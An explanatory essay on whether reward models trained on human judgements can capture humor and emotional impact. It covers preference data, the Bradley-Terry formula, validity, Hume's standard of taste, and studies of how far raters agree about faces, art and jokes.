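# Can learned reward models capture subjective qualities like humor and emotional impact?

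## What a reward model of taste is and what it could be right about

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgements to score a text, an image or a song. Its best-known use is training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which they will pick, and the chatbot then trains against those predictions, because asking people about every attempt would take too long and cost too much. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, after reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as a proxy, useful where the thing people want is hard to specify. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning researchers had long used such models to stand in for a task's rewards, and the modern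 form began as a tool for studying value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

Researchers have trained reward models on judgments of short stories, jokes and cartoon captions, and they give the resulting scores names like "funniness" or "creative quality". A checker can often determine whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct, but the only evidence of whether a joke is funny is how people respond to it. People respond differently, so an accuracy figure for a humor score means little unless the reader knows whose responses it was measured against and what kind of responses they were.

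### Where the judgements come from

A reward model learns from the judgements of people called raters, who can give them in several forms, including ratings. For example, readers of The New Yorker rate entries to the magazine's weekly cartoon caption contest as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) used more than 114 million of these ratings and averaged them for each caption. The magazine's editors separately choose three finalists for each contest, and a model fitted to the readers' ratings won't necessarily agree with the editors' choices.

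Other projects hire their raters. For *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues recruited eleven annotators, trained them for eight hours and had them grade pieces of writing from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative, fit for publication). They then turned the grades into preference pairs, which are pairs of items labeled with the one that a rater, or most raters, preferred. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which piece was better and the grades differed by at least a point. Raters can also compare items directly, without grading them. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a joke-writing competition for language models, uses about 2,500 such comparisons.

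The largest collections of judgements come from people who were not recruited as raters. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these judgements "found" rather than "elicited" and gathered 317 million of them on 2.8 million texts. The judgements are readers' votes, gatekeepers' decisions (whether Saturday Night Live aired a sketch or cut it), prizes and editors' picks.

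Votes taken from online forums need a lot of cleaning. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) built its pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to a prompt. It dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose upvote counts were within 25% of each other. It also kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. A scorer can also be trained without pairs. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) fitted a humor scorer directly to the logarithm of each joke's upvotes on r/Jokes, so that going from 10 upvotes to 100 counts for about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

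Turning ratings into pairs loses the size of the gap between them, so a 3 against a 0 and a 3 against a 2 both become "preferred". Lambert reports that the team behind Meta's language model Llama 2 put the size of the gap back into the training formula, and that the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

### From judgements to a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, this becomes

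P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reward model gives joke A a score of 2 and joke B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win 73% of comparisons. The training loss measures the prediction's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater preferred A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater preferred B. With equal scores, it would be 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each comparison pushes the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make. That probability is 0.27 if the rater preferred A and 0.73 if the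 rater preferred B, so the model changes most when it was confident and wrong.

In practice, developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a single number. The formula has consequences for taste that are easy to overlook.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no zero point and no score at which a joke starts being funny. The highest-scoring joke in a bad batch may still be a bad joke. If raters only compare replies to the same prompt, scores for different prompts may not share a scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". For many purposes this does no harm. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based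 Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to get the order right.

The assumptions behind the formula are more troublesome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three that are often violated in practice: a single score per item determines every preference, preferences are never circular, and it makes no difference who the rater is. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The formula fits a score difference of 1 whether all 100 were nearly indifferent but leaned towards A, or 73 love A and 27 can't stand it. The model treats the 27 dissenting ratings as noise, which may be reasonable for factual answers, but raters who dislike a joke may just have a different sense of humor.

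The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred item higher. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on how researchers choose the pairs. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first paired New Yorker captions that readers had ranked in the top ten with captions ranked around 1,000th, then paired captions ranked in the thirties with captions ranked just past 300th. Both the models and the human experts did worse on the closer pairs. Accuracy figures from different collections are therefore hard to compare, even when they all concern humor.

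### Numbers, written reasons and general-purpose judges

The model in the worked example outputs only a number. Researchers call this type a scalar reward model, or sometimes a sequence classifier. Generative reward models produce their verdict as text, and many write out reasons before giving it. Fein and colleagues trained one generative model to answer with a single letter, A or B, and another to write a rationale first.

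An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade works, with no special training on the raters' judgements. A well-known prompt that Lambert reproduces includes instructions to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants that wrote them. Researchers also use other methods to remove such biases. For example, Fein and colleagues showed each pair of stories to their LLM judges in both orders and averaged the results.

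The terminology is not settled. *RightDiff* (2026) treats LLM judges, scalar models and generative models as separate families, whereas the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common generative reward model. For questions of taste, the important difference is the training data. A model fitted to r/WritingPrompts votes contains information about those voters. An LLM judge has only the general notion of good writing it learned in earlier training, so when its ratings differ from those of a group of raters, they may reflect someone else's taste rather than a lack of taste.

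### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is ranking. The system in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* generates many candidate jokes, and a preference model picks the one to submit. In filtering, the winners become training data. *HumorGen* (2026) used an LLM judge to compare candidate jokes in pairs, converted the results into Elo ratings (the system that ranks chess players), and trained a smaller model on the top-rated jokes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes, the reward model scores the writing, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used generative reward models in a related way, as the training signal for creative writing.

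These uses require different things of a score. To rank twenty finished jokes, the score only has to put those twenty in the right order. In reinforcement learning, the order also has to hold for text that the raters never saw and that training pushes towards whatever scores well. This can lead to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

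### Four things a humor score might be right about

In 2001 the psychologist Richard Wiseman of the University of Hertfordshire opened LaughLab, a website where visitors could submit jokes and rate other people's. Each visitor rated five randomly chosen jokes on a five-point scale, according to the Manchester news site The Manc. By the autumn of 2002 Wiseman had some 2 million votes on 40,000 jokes and had found a winner, CBS News reported in *The World's Funniest Joke*. In the winning joke, two hunters are in the woods when one collapses. The other phones the emergency services and cries that his friend is dead. The operator tells him to stay calm and first make sure. After a silence and then a shot, the hunter comes back on the line and asks what he should do next.

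Imagine a reward model that has learned from the LaughLab votes and gives this joke its highest score.

The model is right about **the verdict of its own raters**, since the hunters joke did come first. How much that is worth depends on reliability, which is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or other raters make it. CBS News notes that the front-runner the previous December was a joke about Sherlock Holmes and Dr. Watson. New jokes and new voters may account for part of the change. But 2 million votes over 40,000 jokes is only about 50 per joke, and if individual marks scatter by roughly a point, chance alone can easily shift an average of 50 marks by a quarter of a point. Jokes near the top could trade places on a second run even if nobody's taste had changed. Disagreement among raters also limits the model by setting a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model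 could reach.

**The verdict of other people.** Wiseman told the comedy site Chortle, in *World's best joke revealed* (2002), that many jokes had received higher ratings from certain groups, but that the winning joke had universal appeal. Suppose everyone gives the hunters joke a 4, while half the voters give a surreal joke a 5 and the other half give it a 2. The hunters joke wins by 4 to 3.5, even though half the voters prefer the surreal one. Votes also differed by country. BusinessMirror's *The World's Funniest Joke* (2022) quotes Wiseman as saying that people in France, Denmark and Belgium liked surreal humor.

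These differences were also only among people willing and able to fill in joke surveys on the internet, as Radiolab pointed out in *A Joke's a Joke the World Around?* (2010). The philosopher Alva Noë noted in NHPR's *What Is The Funniest Joke In The World?* that the site was only in English. *Knock, knock! In pursuit of a grand unified theory of humour*, from Jesus College, Cambridge, describes a separate survey by the writer William Hartston in which every joke was at least one person's favourite. Transfer is how far a reward model's accuracy holds for people or material unlike those it learned from. A model trained on LaughLab votes could have perfect accuracy on LaughLab voters but transfer poorly to, say, Danish teenagers, and further testing on LaughLab voters could not reveal this.

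A person's rating of a text can differ from their felt reaction to it. Someone can give the hunters joke a 4 out of 5 without laughing because they admire its construction, or laugh out loud and mark it down because it is about a killing. Readers can also call a story moving without crying. The reaction also depends on things outside the text. *Is your funniest joke falling flat?*, an article in Discover, describes an experiment in which people rated jokes as funnier if they had heard words from the punchline between one and fifteen minutes earlier. A reward model that reads only the joke must give it the same score whether or not the listener had heard those words.

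Some researchers have tried to reward laughter directly. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) rewarded a chatbot based on how likely a second language model, replying as the other participant, was to begin its reply with laughter. This is closer in form to what a comedian wants, but the reward still comes from predicted text rather than from a person laughing.

The relevant standard is construct validity, which is how far a score reflects the quality it is named after rather than something that merely goes with it. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whom *DesignTaste* (2026) cites, held that each specific interpretation of a score needs its own evidence. A preference label supplies very little evidence because it records which item won but, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, not which qualities decided the matter or how much each one counted. The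 model can then learn to reward anything that tends to accompany winning. In the Reddit stories that Fein and colleagues collected, the preferred story was the longer one in 65% of pairs, and a model they trained without correcting for this scored the longer story higher in most cases. Spangher and colleagues screened their data for similar shortcuts, including the time of day a text was posted.

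LaughLab has a version of the same problem. Noë reports that Wiseman found the best jokes tended to be short. A model trained on the votes would presumably learn to favor brevity, but we can't tell from the votes whether brevity is part of what makes the hunters joke funny or just suits people clicking through five jokes on a screen.

**The response of an audience after release** comes from people who meet the finished work in ordinary life rather than in a test. Wiseman partly approximated this when he took LaughLab favourites to a comedy club in Pasadena. Tad Friend of The New Yorker describes the evening in *What's So Funny* (available on Magzter). The host, Debi Gutierrez, was to tell jokes that Americans had liked on the site, and Wiseman was to tell those that the British had liked. A live response depends on the teller and the room as well as the joke. Friend reports that the crowd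 whooped when Gutierrez called her guest "Dr. Dick", a line that was not in the database.

The hunters joke has kept circulating since, but mostly under the title of world's funniest joke. Newspapers printed it that way in 2002, and a popular YouTube channel brought it back under the same title almost twenty years later. Counting its reappearances would make the reward model look very good, although much of that reach surely comes from the title. Asking people who hear it under that title whether the joke deserves it could give a different result. The podcast Science Vs, for example, has a chapter headed "Why the winning joke isn't funny" in *The Funniest Joke in the World*.

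Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome, such as ticket sales, laughs per minute in a theater or the number of people who pass a joke on. Material that does well on one of these outcomes can do poorly on another, so a claim of predictive validity has to name the outcome, preferably before the results are in. When a model is fitted to upvotes on r/Jokes, its raters are also a real audience, since they came for the jokes. If the model predicts next month's upvotes there, it has forecast an audience's response, but only for the audience it learned from.

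## The main answers and where they part

Researchers give four broad answers to the question of what a score for humor or emotional impact can get right. The answers overlap, and some authors hold parts of two. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some comes from an old ambiguity in the word "funny", which can mean that something makes people laugh or that it deserves a laugh.

### A model can learn taste from enough of the right judgements

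The optimistic answer is that a model lacks taste mainly because it lacks data. Zhou and colleagues, who trained a model to rank New Yorker captions, take this position at the end of their paper. They argue that no automatic check can replace human judgement here, and that knowing why a joke works isn't enough. In their experiments, a language model could explain a caption well and still fail to pick the one readers preferred, so they concluded that it lacked that particular crowd's taste. They tried telling the model to judge as a certain kind of person, such as a lawyer, a literature student or Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who co-wrote the paper. This helped little, but training on the crowd's own choices helped a lot. If the same holds elsewhere, the remedy is to collect preferences in many creative fields and from many groups.

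They accept that their data reflect one audience, roughly the readers of The New Yorker, and treat this as a reason to collect more. They also concede that collecting data for every field, culture and individual is "prohibitively difficult", and they hope for models that learn how preferences work in general. That hope is much more speculative than the claim about captions, because a model could learn one audience's taste very well without learning anything about how tastes vary.

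Fein and colleagues rely on a stronger premise, that people's preferences in creative work converge. They point out that Master of Fine Arts programs assign very similar reading lists, that many arts have a recognized canon, and that expert writers in a 1982 study largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose. They argue that judgement of writing comes from emotion and shared experience, which language models don't have. Models can still have a record of what people preferred, so teaching them taste may amount to "curating a great reading list".

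Similar reading lists are ambiguous evidence for this. Teachers may each admire the same books independently, or they may assign them because they studied them as students and look at what other programs assign. The premise also concerns teachers and expert writers, while the training data are Reddit votes. Fein and colleagues partly address this mismatch by reading 50 of their pairs closely. The winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, many of the losing ones felt dry, and grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the two. The sample is small, but it suggests that the votes partly reflect qualities readers care about.

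### Reward models learn habits and surface cues

Critics can accept that a reward model predicts its raters' choices and still doubt that it has learned anything about quality. *Beyond Correctness* develops this argument most fully. Standard tests of reward models mostly cover safety, factual errors and obedience to instructions. In an ordinary pair of texts, the better one usually has fewer mistakes, so a model that only detects mistakes will often choose correctly. Testing whether the model has learned anything about originality, style or emotional force requires comparing texts that are equally correct and similar in length. If accuracy then falls sharply, as it did for the scalar models in the paper's test, the earlier success probably came from detecting errors.

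The paper's authors also found large swings in performance between genres. A model that had learned what makes writing good in general should do about as well on poems as on scripts, so they inferred that the models use narrow rules of thumb. Fein and colleagues themselves cite related evidence that, on general tasks such as dialogue and summarizing, style explained LLM judges' verdicts more often than substance did.

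This is a good argument against the view that a general-purpose reward model already has taste, but a weaker one against the claim that a model could acquire taste by training on the right judgements. The test used existing scalar models from other projects, and one of them, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics. Its trouble with poetry is little evidence of what a model could learn from 40,000 comparisons of short stories. Some of the models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict did much better. The authors take this as a sign that the usual design is at fault, and don't conclude that reward models can't acquire taste.

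What the critics mean by "genuine quality" is also open to question. *Beyond Correctness* judges quality by the grades of trained annotators who shared a rubric, and those annotators may have habits of their own. The paper objects that Fein and colleagues use Reddit upvotes, which mix preference with popularity and timing. That complaint is fair, but it concerns the choice of raters, and someone who believes that models can learn taste could accept it and find better raters.

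### There is no single taste to learn

If people's tastes differ and nobody is mistaken, a single score for a joke represents an average that may match no actual person's taste.

A small calculation shows what this costs. Say that 60% of an audience belong to a group whose members choose joke A over joke B nine times in ten, and that the other 40% choose B nine times in ten. Across the whole audience, A wins

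0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

or 58% of comparisons. No single pair of scores can predict more than 58% of these choices, however much data the developer collects, so 58% looks like the noise ceiling. With separate scores for each group, a model could get 90% right. The proposal, then, is to replace a function of the joke, r(joke), with a function of the joke and the person, r(joke, person), or at least of the joke and the group.

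Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, make the general case against what they call a universal preference. They argue that users want different answers to the same request, and that a benchmark with one right answer per pair can't test whether a reward model adapts to the user. They criticize *Beyond Correctness*, among others, for applying one fixed standard to everybody. In their own benchmark, language models write four answers to each request, varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then write a tailored request for each answer that makes it the right one. For example, one request about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. A good reward model should rank the answers differently for each tailored request.

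This tests whether a model can follow a stated preference, but taste in humor is often harder to state. People who love slapstick don't usually say so when they ask for a joke, and many couldn't describe their own sense of humor accurately. Zhou and colleagues got disappointing results from describing a type of reader to the model, which also suggests that descriptions are a poor guide to taste. A model can instead learn from each person's past choices, but it then has much less data, since one person will have rated perhaps dozens of jokes while a crowd has rated millions. Developers can compromise by modeling groups of people with similar tastes, provided that such groups exist.

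Some uses don't need any of this. A magazine that can print only one caption has to choose for all its readers, and in the example above it should print A.

### The audience makes part of its own response

A reward model that predicted exactly what every listener would think of a song on hearing it alone might still be unable to predict whether the song would become a hit. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, reach this view from a puzzle about the entertainment business. Experts with plenty of market research routinely fail to pick hits in advance, even though hits sell many times more than the average work, which suggests that they are much better.

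Social influence can explain both the unequal sales and the experts' failure to pick winners. If people are influenced by what others have chosen as well as by quality, early choices attract later ones, and luck plays a part in which work gets the early lead. An older explanation, that small differences in quality produce large differences in sales, accounts for the inequality but not for the experts' failures, because picking winners would be easy if quality were known and determined success.

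The extreme case is Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. Two equally good songs start with one download each. Every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far, so a song with 70% of the downloads has a 70% chance of getting the next one. Each song's share settles in the long run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even perfect knowledge of the songs would not help forecast the result. Real listeners also judge the songs for themselves, so the question is how closely real markets resemble the urn.

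Salganik and colleagues define "inherent unpredictability" as the extent to which indistinguishable groups of people, given the same songs and starting conditions, end up with different hits. They found a good deal of it in an artificial music market, although the best songs rarely did badly. They "conjecture" that the same mechanism explains why real experts fail.

This argument is more compatible with the optimistic one than it first appears. Salganik and colleagues measure a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see one another's choices. A reward model trained on raters who work alone is meant to learn much the same thing, and the argument gives no reason to think it will fail. The limit is on predicting success from quality. But the argument does cast doubt on training data such as upvotes, since Reddit users often see how a story is doing before they vote, and popular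 stories appear more prominently on the page.

The best-known version of the pessimistic view comes from the screenwriter William Goldman, who wrote "Nobody knows anything" in his 1983 memoir *Adventures in the Screen Trade*. Charity's *William Goldman obituary* calls it the book's most quoted sentence. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Nobody Knows Anything’; Yep, He’s Still Got That Right* includes the sentences that go with it, in which Goldman wrote that no one in the film business "knows for a certainty what's going to work", and that every film is a guess and, "if you're lucky, an educated one". People usually quote the line without these sentences, which makes it sound like a claim that all forecasts are worthless. A reward model that made the guess somewhat better educated would not contradict Goldman.

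### Causing a laugh and deserving one

These arguments use words like "funny" and "quality" in more than one way. A joke is funny in the causal sense if it makes people laugh or feel amused, and funny in the merit sense if amusement is the right response to it, whether or not anyone is amused.

David Hume set out the difficulty in the eighteenth century. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, begins with a philosophy on which "all sentiment is right". If a thousand people hold different opinions about a matter of fact, at most one opinion is true. If a thousand people have different feelings about a poem, none of them is wrong, because a feeling makes no claim about anything beyond itself. Hume then observes that nobody sticks to this consistently. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as mistaken as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. (His other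 example has aged badly. He thought it equally absurd to rank John Bunyan with Joseph Addison, and Bunyan's reputation has since held up at least as well as Addison's.)

Hume looks to qualified judges. He argues that beauty exists only in the mind, but that some qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce the feeling of it, and some people detect those qualities better than others. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume says a good judge of art has good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He takes the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste.

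The obvious objection is that we then need to know who the good judges are. Hume replies that this is at least a question of fact, which people can investigate and argue about. He admits that the two tasters would have been just as right if nobody had emptied the cask and found the key, but it would have been much harder to prove. Developers of humor scores are usually in that position, because they have no independent evidence to show whose judgment of a joke is right.

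Hume's essay implies that, for anyone collecting ratings, ten careful judges may be more useful than ten thousand careless ones, and that the conditions of judging matter. He recommends a calm mind and more than one reading of any important work, because the first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought". Rereading suits poems better than jokes, because few people find a joke funnier the second time.

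Hume also accepts that some differences in taste are not mistakes. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and comedy in particular often fails to amuse people from other countries or periods. So he gives some support both to those who want better raters and to those who want separate models for separate groups. The hard part in practice is telling whether two raters disagree because one is inattentive or because they have different and equally good tastes.

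Recent philosophers have developed the merit reading for humor. Gaut (1998), in *Just Joking*, argues that ancient Romans may have found it hilarious to watch animals tear slaves apart, but that would not show that it was funny. Justin D'Arms makes a similar point in Scarantino's interview with him, *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (2016). When people argue over whether something is funny, they are arguing about whether to be amused by it, and a survey can't settle that. D'Arms describes laughing at his boss's joke at a party and realizing later that the joke was weak. The amusement was sincere, so even a perfect measurement of what the listener felt would have overrated the joke.

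If someone at dinner makes a cruel joke about your friend and the whole table laughs, then on the causal reading the joke was funny to that table, and a score that predicted the laughter was valid. On the merit reading, neither the laughter nor the cruelty settles whether the joke was good. You may think that a loyal friend should have been angry, but D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue in "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000) that it is a mistake to conclude from this that the joke wasn't funny. Moral reasons against being amused are reasons of the wrong kind, because they don't bear on whether amusement fits the joke.

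Gaut disagrees in part. He thinks a vicious attitude expressed through a joke counts against its humor, though a clever enough joke can still be funny. One of his examples is the British politician Denis Healey's remark that an attack by Geoffrey Howe was like "being savaged by a dead sheep". Gaut says this is funny because it is accurate and Howe could take it, but the same words aimed at a fragile man would be flawed as humor. Sharadin holds that a joke's immorality can make it either less funny or more so. A developer can ask raters about cruelty and funniness separately without resolving this disagreement.

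Philosophers trade mock proofs in the style of famous thinkers. In "Plato's proof that p", Socrates asks whether it is not true that p, and ten listeners agree with him. People who know Plato's dialogues tend to like the joke, but guests at a wedding probably wouldn't laugh. On the causal reading, it is funny in a philosophy department and unfunny at the wedding, so a valid score would have to take the audience as an input. *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes* (Patridge and Jordan, 2017) discusses such jokes and defends a merit reading, on which the guests' ignorance doesn't make the joke unfunny. They merely lack the knowledge they would need to see why it is funny. On this account, a high score can be correct even if nobody laughs, though the social setting can still alter the reasons for amusement, so the joke need not be equally funny everywhere.

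This risks excusing any joke that fails. For the Plato joke, one can test the excuse by asking whether the guests have read the dialogues. The excuse is much less convincing when listeners understand a surreal joke and don't like it. Patridge and Jordan handle such cases by saying that a good joke makes amusement reasonable without requiring it, so a person who isn't amused need not be wrong.

If Patridge and Jordan are right, preference pairs measure merit poorly. A rater may think joke A is just as good as joke B but pick B because they aren't in the mood for A. Patridge and Jordan also think it rather silly to dispute whether Picasso or Matisse was the better artist, as the two may be great in ways that don't share a scale, whereas a scalar reward model puts everything on one scale by design.

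The two readings therefore need different evidence. A causal score is valid if it predicts how a specified audience responds in specified circumstances. A merit score is valid if it agrees with well-qualified judges under good conditions and ignores reactions that have nothing to do with the joke, such as laughter out of deference to the boss. Zhou and colleagues treat the crowd's ranking as correct, so when Mankoff, who created the caption contest, disagreed with the crowd, they counted this as his error, though Hume might have thought the crowd was wrong. *Beyond Correctness* is closer to the merit reading, with trained annotators as the good judges.

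### The questions that evidence can settle

No experiment will show which meaning of "funny" is right, but the four answers also make factual claims that can turn out true or false.

1. How far do people agree about what is funny, beautiful or moving? The argument from converging preferences needs a lot of agreement. Stable differences between groups would favor separate models. If people mostly disagree with their own earlier ratings, no kind of model can do well.
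2. How well do reward models match the people they learned from? If they do badly even with plenty of data, the optimistic answer fails at the first step.
3. Do the scores hold for other people and other material? A model that relies on surface cues should fail when the cues change. A model that has learned one crowd's taste should fail when the crowd changes, which is a different failure with a different remedy.
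4. Does a score for emotional impact track what people feel, or only what they say about a text?
5. How well do test screenings and pilot tests forecast audiences? In these tests real people respond to something close to the finished work, so nobody can blame a bad forecast on a reward model.
6. How well do models predict hits? Consistent success from the work alone would count heavily against Goldman.
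7. How much of a hit do other people's choices make? The answer puts a limit on every forecast from the work, whether a person or a model makes it.
8. What happens when another model trains to please the score? If the score reflects quality, the writing should improve along with it. If it reflects surface cues, training will produce more of the cues.

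## How far people agree about what is funny, beautiful or moving

If two raters give the same joke a 2 and a 5, their tastes may differ or one of them may have been careless, and you can't tell which from a single round of ratings. A reward model given each rater's identity could learn to predict differences in taste, but no model can learn to predict carelessness.

### Shared taste, private taste and noise

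Psychologists get around this by having the same people rate the same items twice. They then treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + person + (person × item) + noise.

The item term is how far above or below the other items raters place an item on average. The person term is how generous a rater is with marks. The interaction, or person × item term, is a rater's repeatable disagreement with everyone else about a particular item. Noise is whatever changes between sessions. Suppose three jokes average 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and Maya gives them 5, 4 and 3. If she gives the same marks a week later, she has unusual taste. If she gives them 3, 4 and 5 instead, her first marks were mostly noise.

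*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) applied this method to faces. Thirty-one people rated the attractiveness of 77 photographs on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Differences between faces made up 34% of the variance (the spread in the ratings), interactions between rater and face 33%, differences in raters' overall generosity 13% and noise 18%. Hönekopp calls the differences between faces shared taste and the interactions private taste, so the private share of stable taste was 33 / (33 + 34), or 49%. The private share was 56% in an experiment with Asian, Black and white faces and raters, and 44% in one with 100 students.

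These figures leave out differences in how high people's marks are overall. If people who give low marks really do like the faces less, those differences also count as taste, and the private share rises to between 57% and 65%. Some evidence supports this, since the students who gave higher marks also tended to look at the faces for longer. Smithsonian Magazine's *What's Beautiful?* describes a later survey of thousands of volunteers in which shared preferences again accounted for only about half of a face's appeal.

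Researchers had often written that people largely agree about faces. Hönekopp traces this to a misreading of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that estimates how closely the averages from one group of raters would match those from another group of the same size. For n raters whose ratings correlate at r on average, it is

alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With 80 raters whose scores correlate at 0.10, alpha is 0.90. In the first face experiment, alpha was 0.95, although scores from pairs of raters correlated at only about 0.40.

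A low correlation between different people's ratings doesn't by itself show that their tastes differ, because each person's own ratings may also change from week to week. If people's ratings correlated at 0.40 both with each other's and with their own a week later, all of their stable taste would be shared. Their ratings correlated at 0.40 with each other's but at 0.74 with their own, so much of their stable taste could be private.

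The private share also depends on which items people rate. Hönekopp reanalyzed the data using only the faces in the middle half for attractiveness, and the private share rose to 84%. With only the top and bottom quarters, it fell to 35%. The amount of private taste hardly changed, but people had far more to agree about when the faces differed a lot. So researchers can make taste look universal by including some very bad items, or almost entirely personal by comparing only good ones, and this applies to humor datasets too.

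### From faces to paintings

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared how much people agreed about images of faces, landscapes, building exteriors, interiors and artworks. People rated how pleasing they found each image in one task, and pressed keys rapidly to keep their favorites on the screen in another (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). On both tasks, they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and not much about buildings or art.

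Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, used one study's open data to recalculate how well each person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's. The correlations were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, gives much lower figures for the same study, from 66% for faces to 8% for art. The two sets are compatible if Chamberlain's figures are correlations between pairs of people. Individual differences cancel out in an average, so a person's correlation with the average of a large group is roughly the square root of the correlation between two individuals. The square root of 0.08 is 0.28, close to the 0.31 for artworks. A model can therefore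 predict a group's average ratings well but still be poor at predicting individual ratings.

Careless rating doesn't seem to explain the low agreement about buildings. In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues had the same people judge landscapes and building exteriors. Their judgements were equally reliable for both, but they agreed with one another more about the landscapes.

Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes, unlike buildings and art, matter to everyone's behavior in similar ways. Bruder and colleagues tested a version of this idea on voices by asking 62 people to rate 22 singers in several styles. They expected listeners to agree most about lullabies, as the most universal kind of song, and least about opera. Listeners agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop, so the idea may not apply to sound. Preferences were highly individual in every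 style.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, repeated Hönekopp's procedure with 95 women, 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Among those who rated by their own taste, private taste's share was 36% for faces and 74% for art, again leaving out differences in how generously people rated overall. Two people's ratings of the art correlated at only about 0.2, although Cronbach's alpha was 0.92.

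Leder and colleagues told the other participants to ignore their own taste and rate as people in general would, but the private share for art fell only to 68%. Asking raters to be objective will probably not produce much consensus, at least with abstract art.

Fein and colleagues argue for teaching models taste on the assumption that people's preferences in creative work converge. These results make that assumption look doubtful, since stories and jokes are human artifacts, like paintings and buildings. But abstract art is an extreme case. Leder and colleagues cite evidence that people agree more about representational art, perhaps because they find the same meaning in it, and readers of a story also find much of the same meaning in it.

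### Jokes

Two people who agree that most jokes in a collection are terrible will have correlated ratings even if they disagree about all the others. This may explain why an early study seemed to show that people generally agree about jokes. The GroupLens project reported fairly high correlations between users' ratings of jokes from rec.humor, an unmoderated internet newsgroup, but *Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2001) points out that 75% of those jokes had received the lowest possible mark.

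Goldberg and colleagues chose more varied jokes for Jester, a website that recommended jokes to its visitors. By 2001 it had about 2.5 million ratings from 57,000 people on 100 jokes. Visitors rated each joke by clicking on a bar that ran from −10 to +10. When the researchers predicted each rating from the joke's average, they were off by 20.3% of the scale on average, or about four points. This error is large enough that a typical visitor might rate a joke averaging +2 at +6 or −2.

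Recent datasets also show low agreement. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) had 20 people aged 18 to 70 rate each of 10,000 short texts. The usual measure for such data is Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike Cronbach's, doesn't rise just because there are more raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.12 for these funniness ratings and 0.16 for another set of 27,282 tweets. Expertise may not help much. Comedians who judged the originality of jokes reached 0.19 on kappa, a similar measure, which gives little support to Hume's hope that qualified judges will converge.

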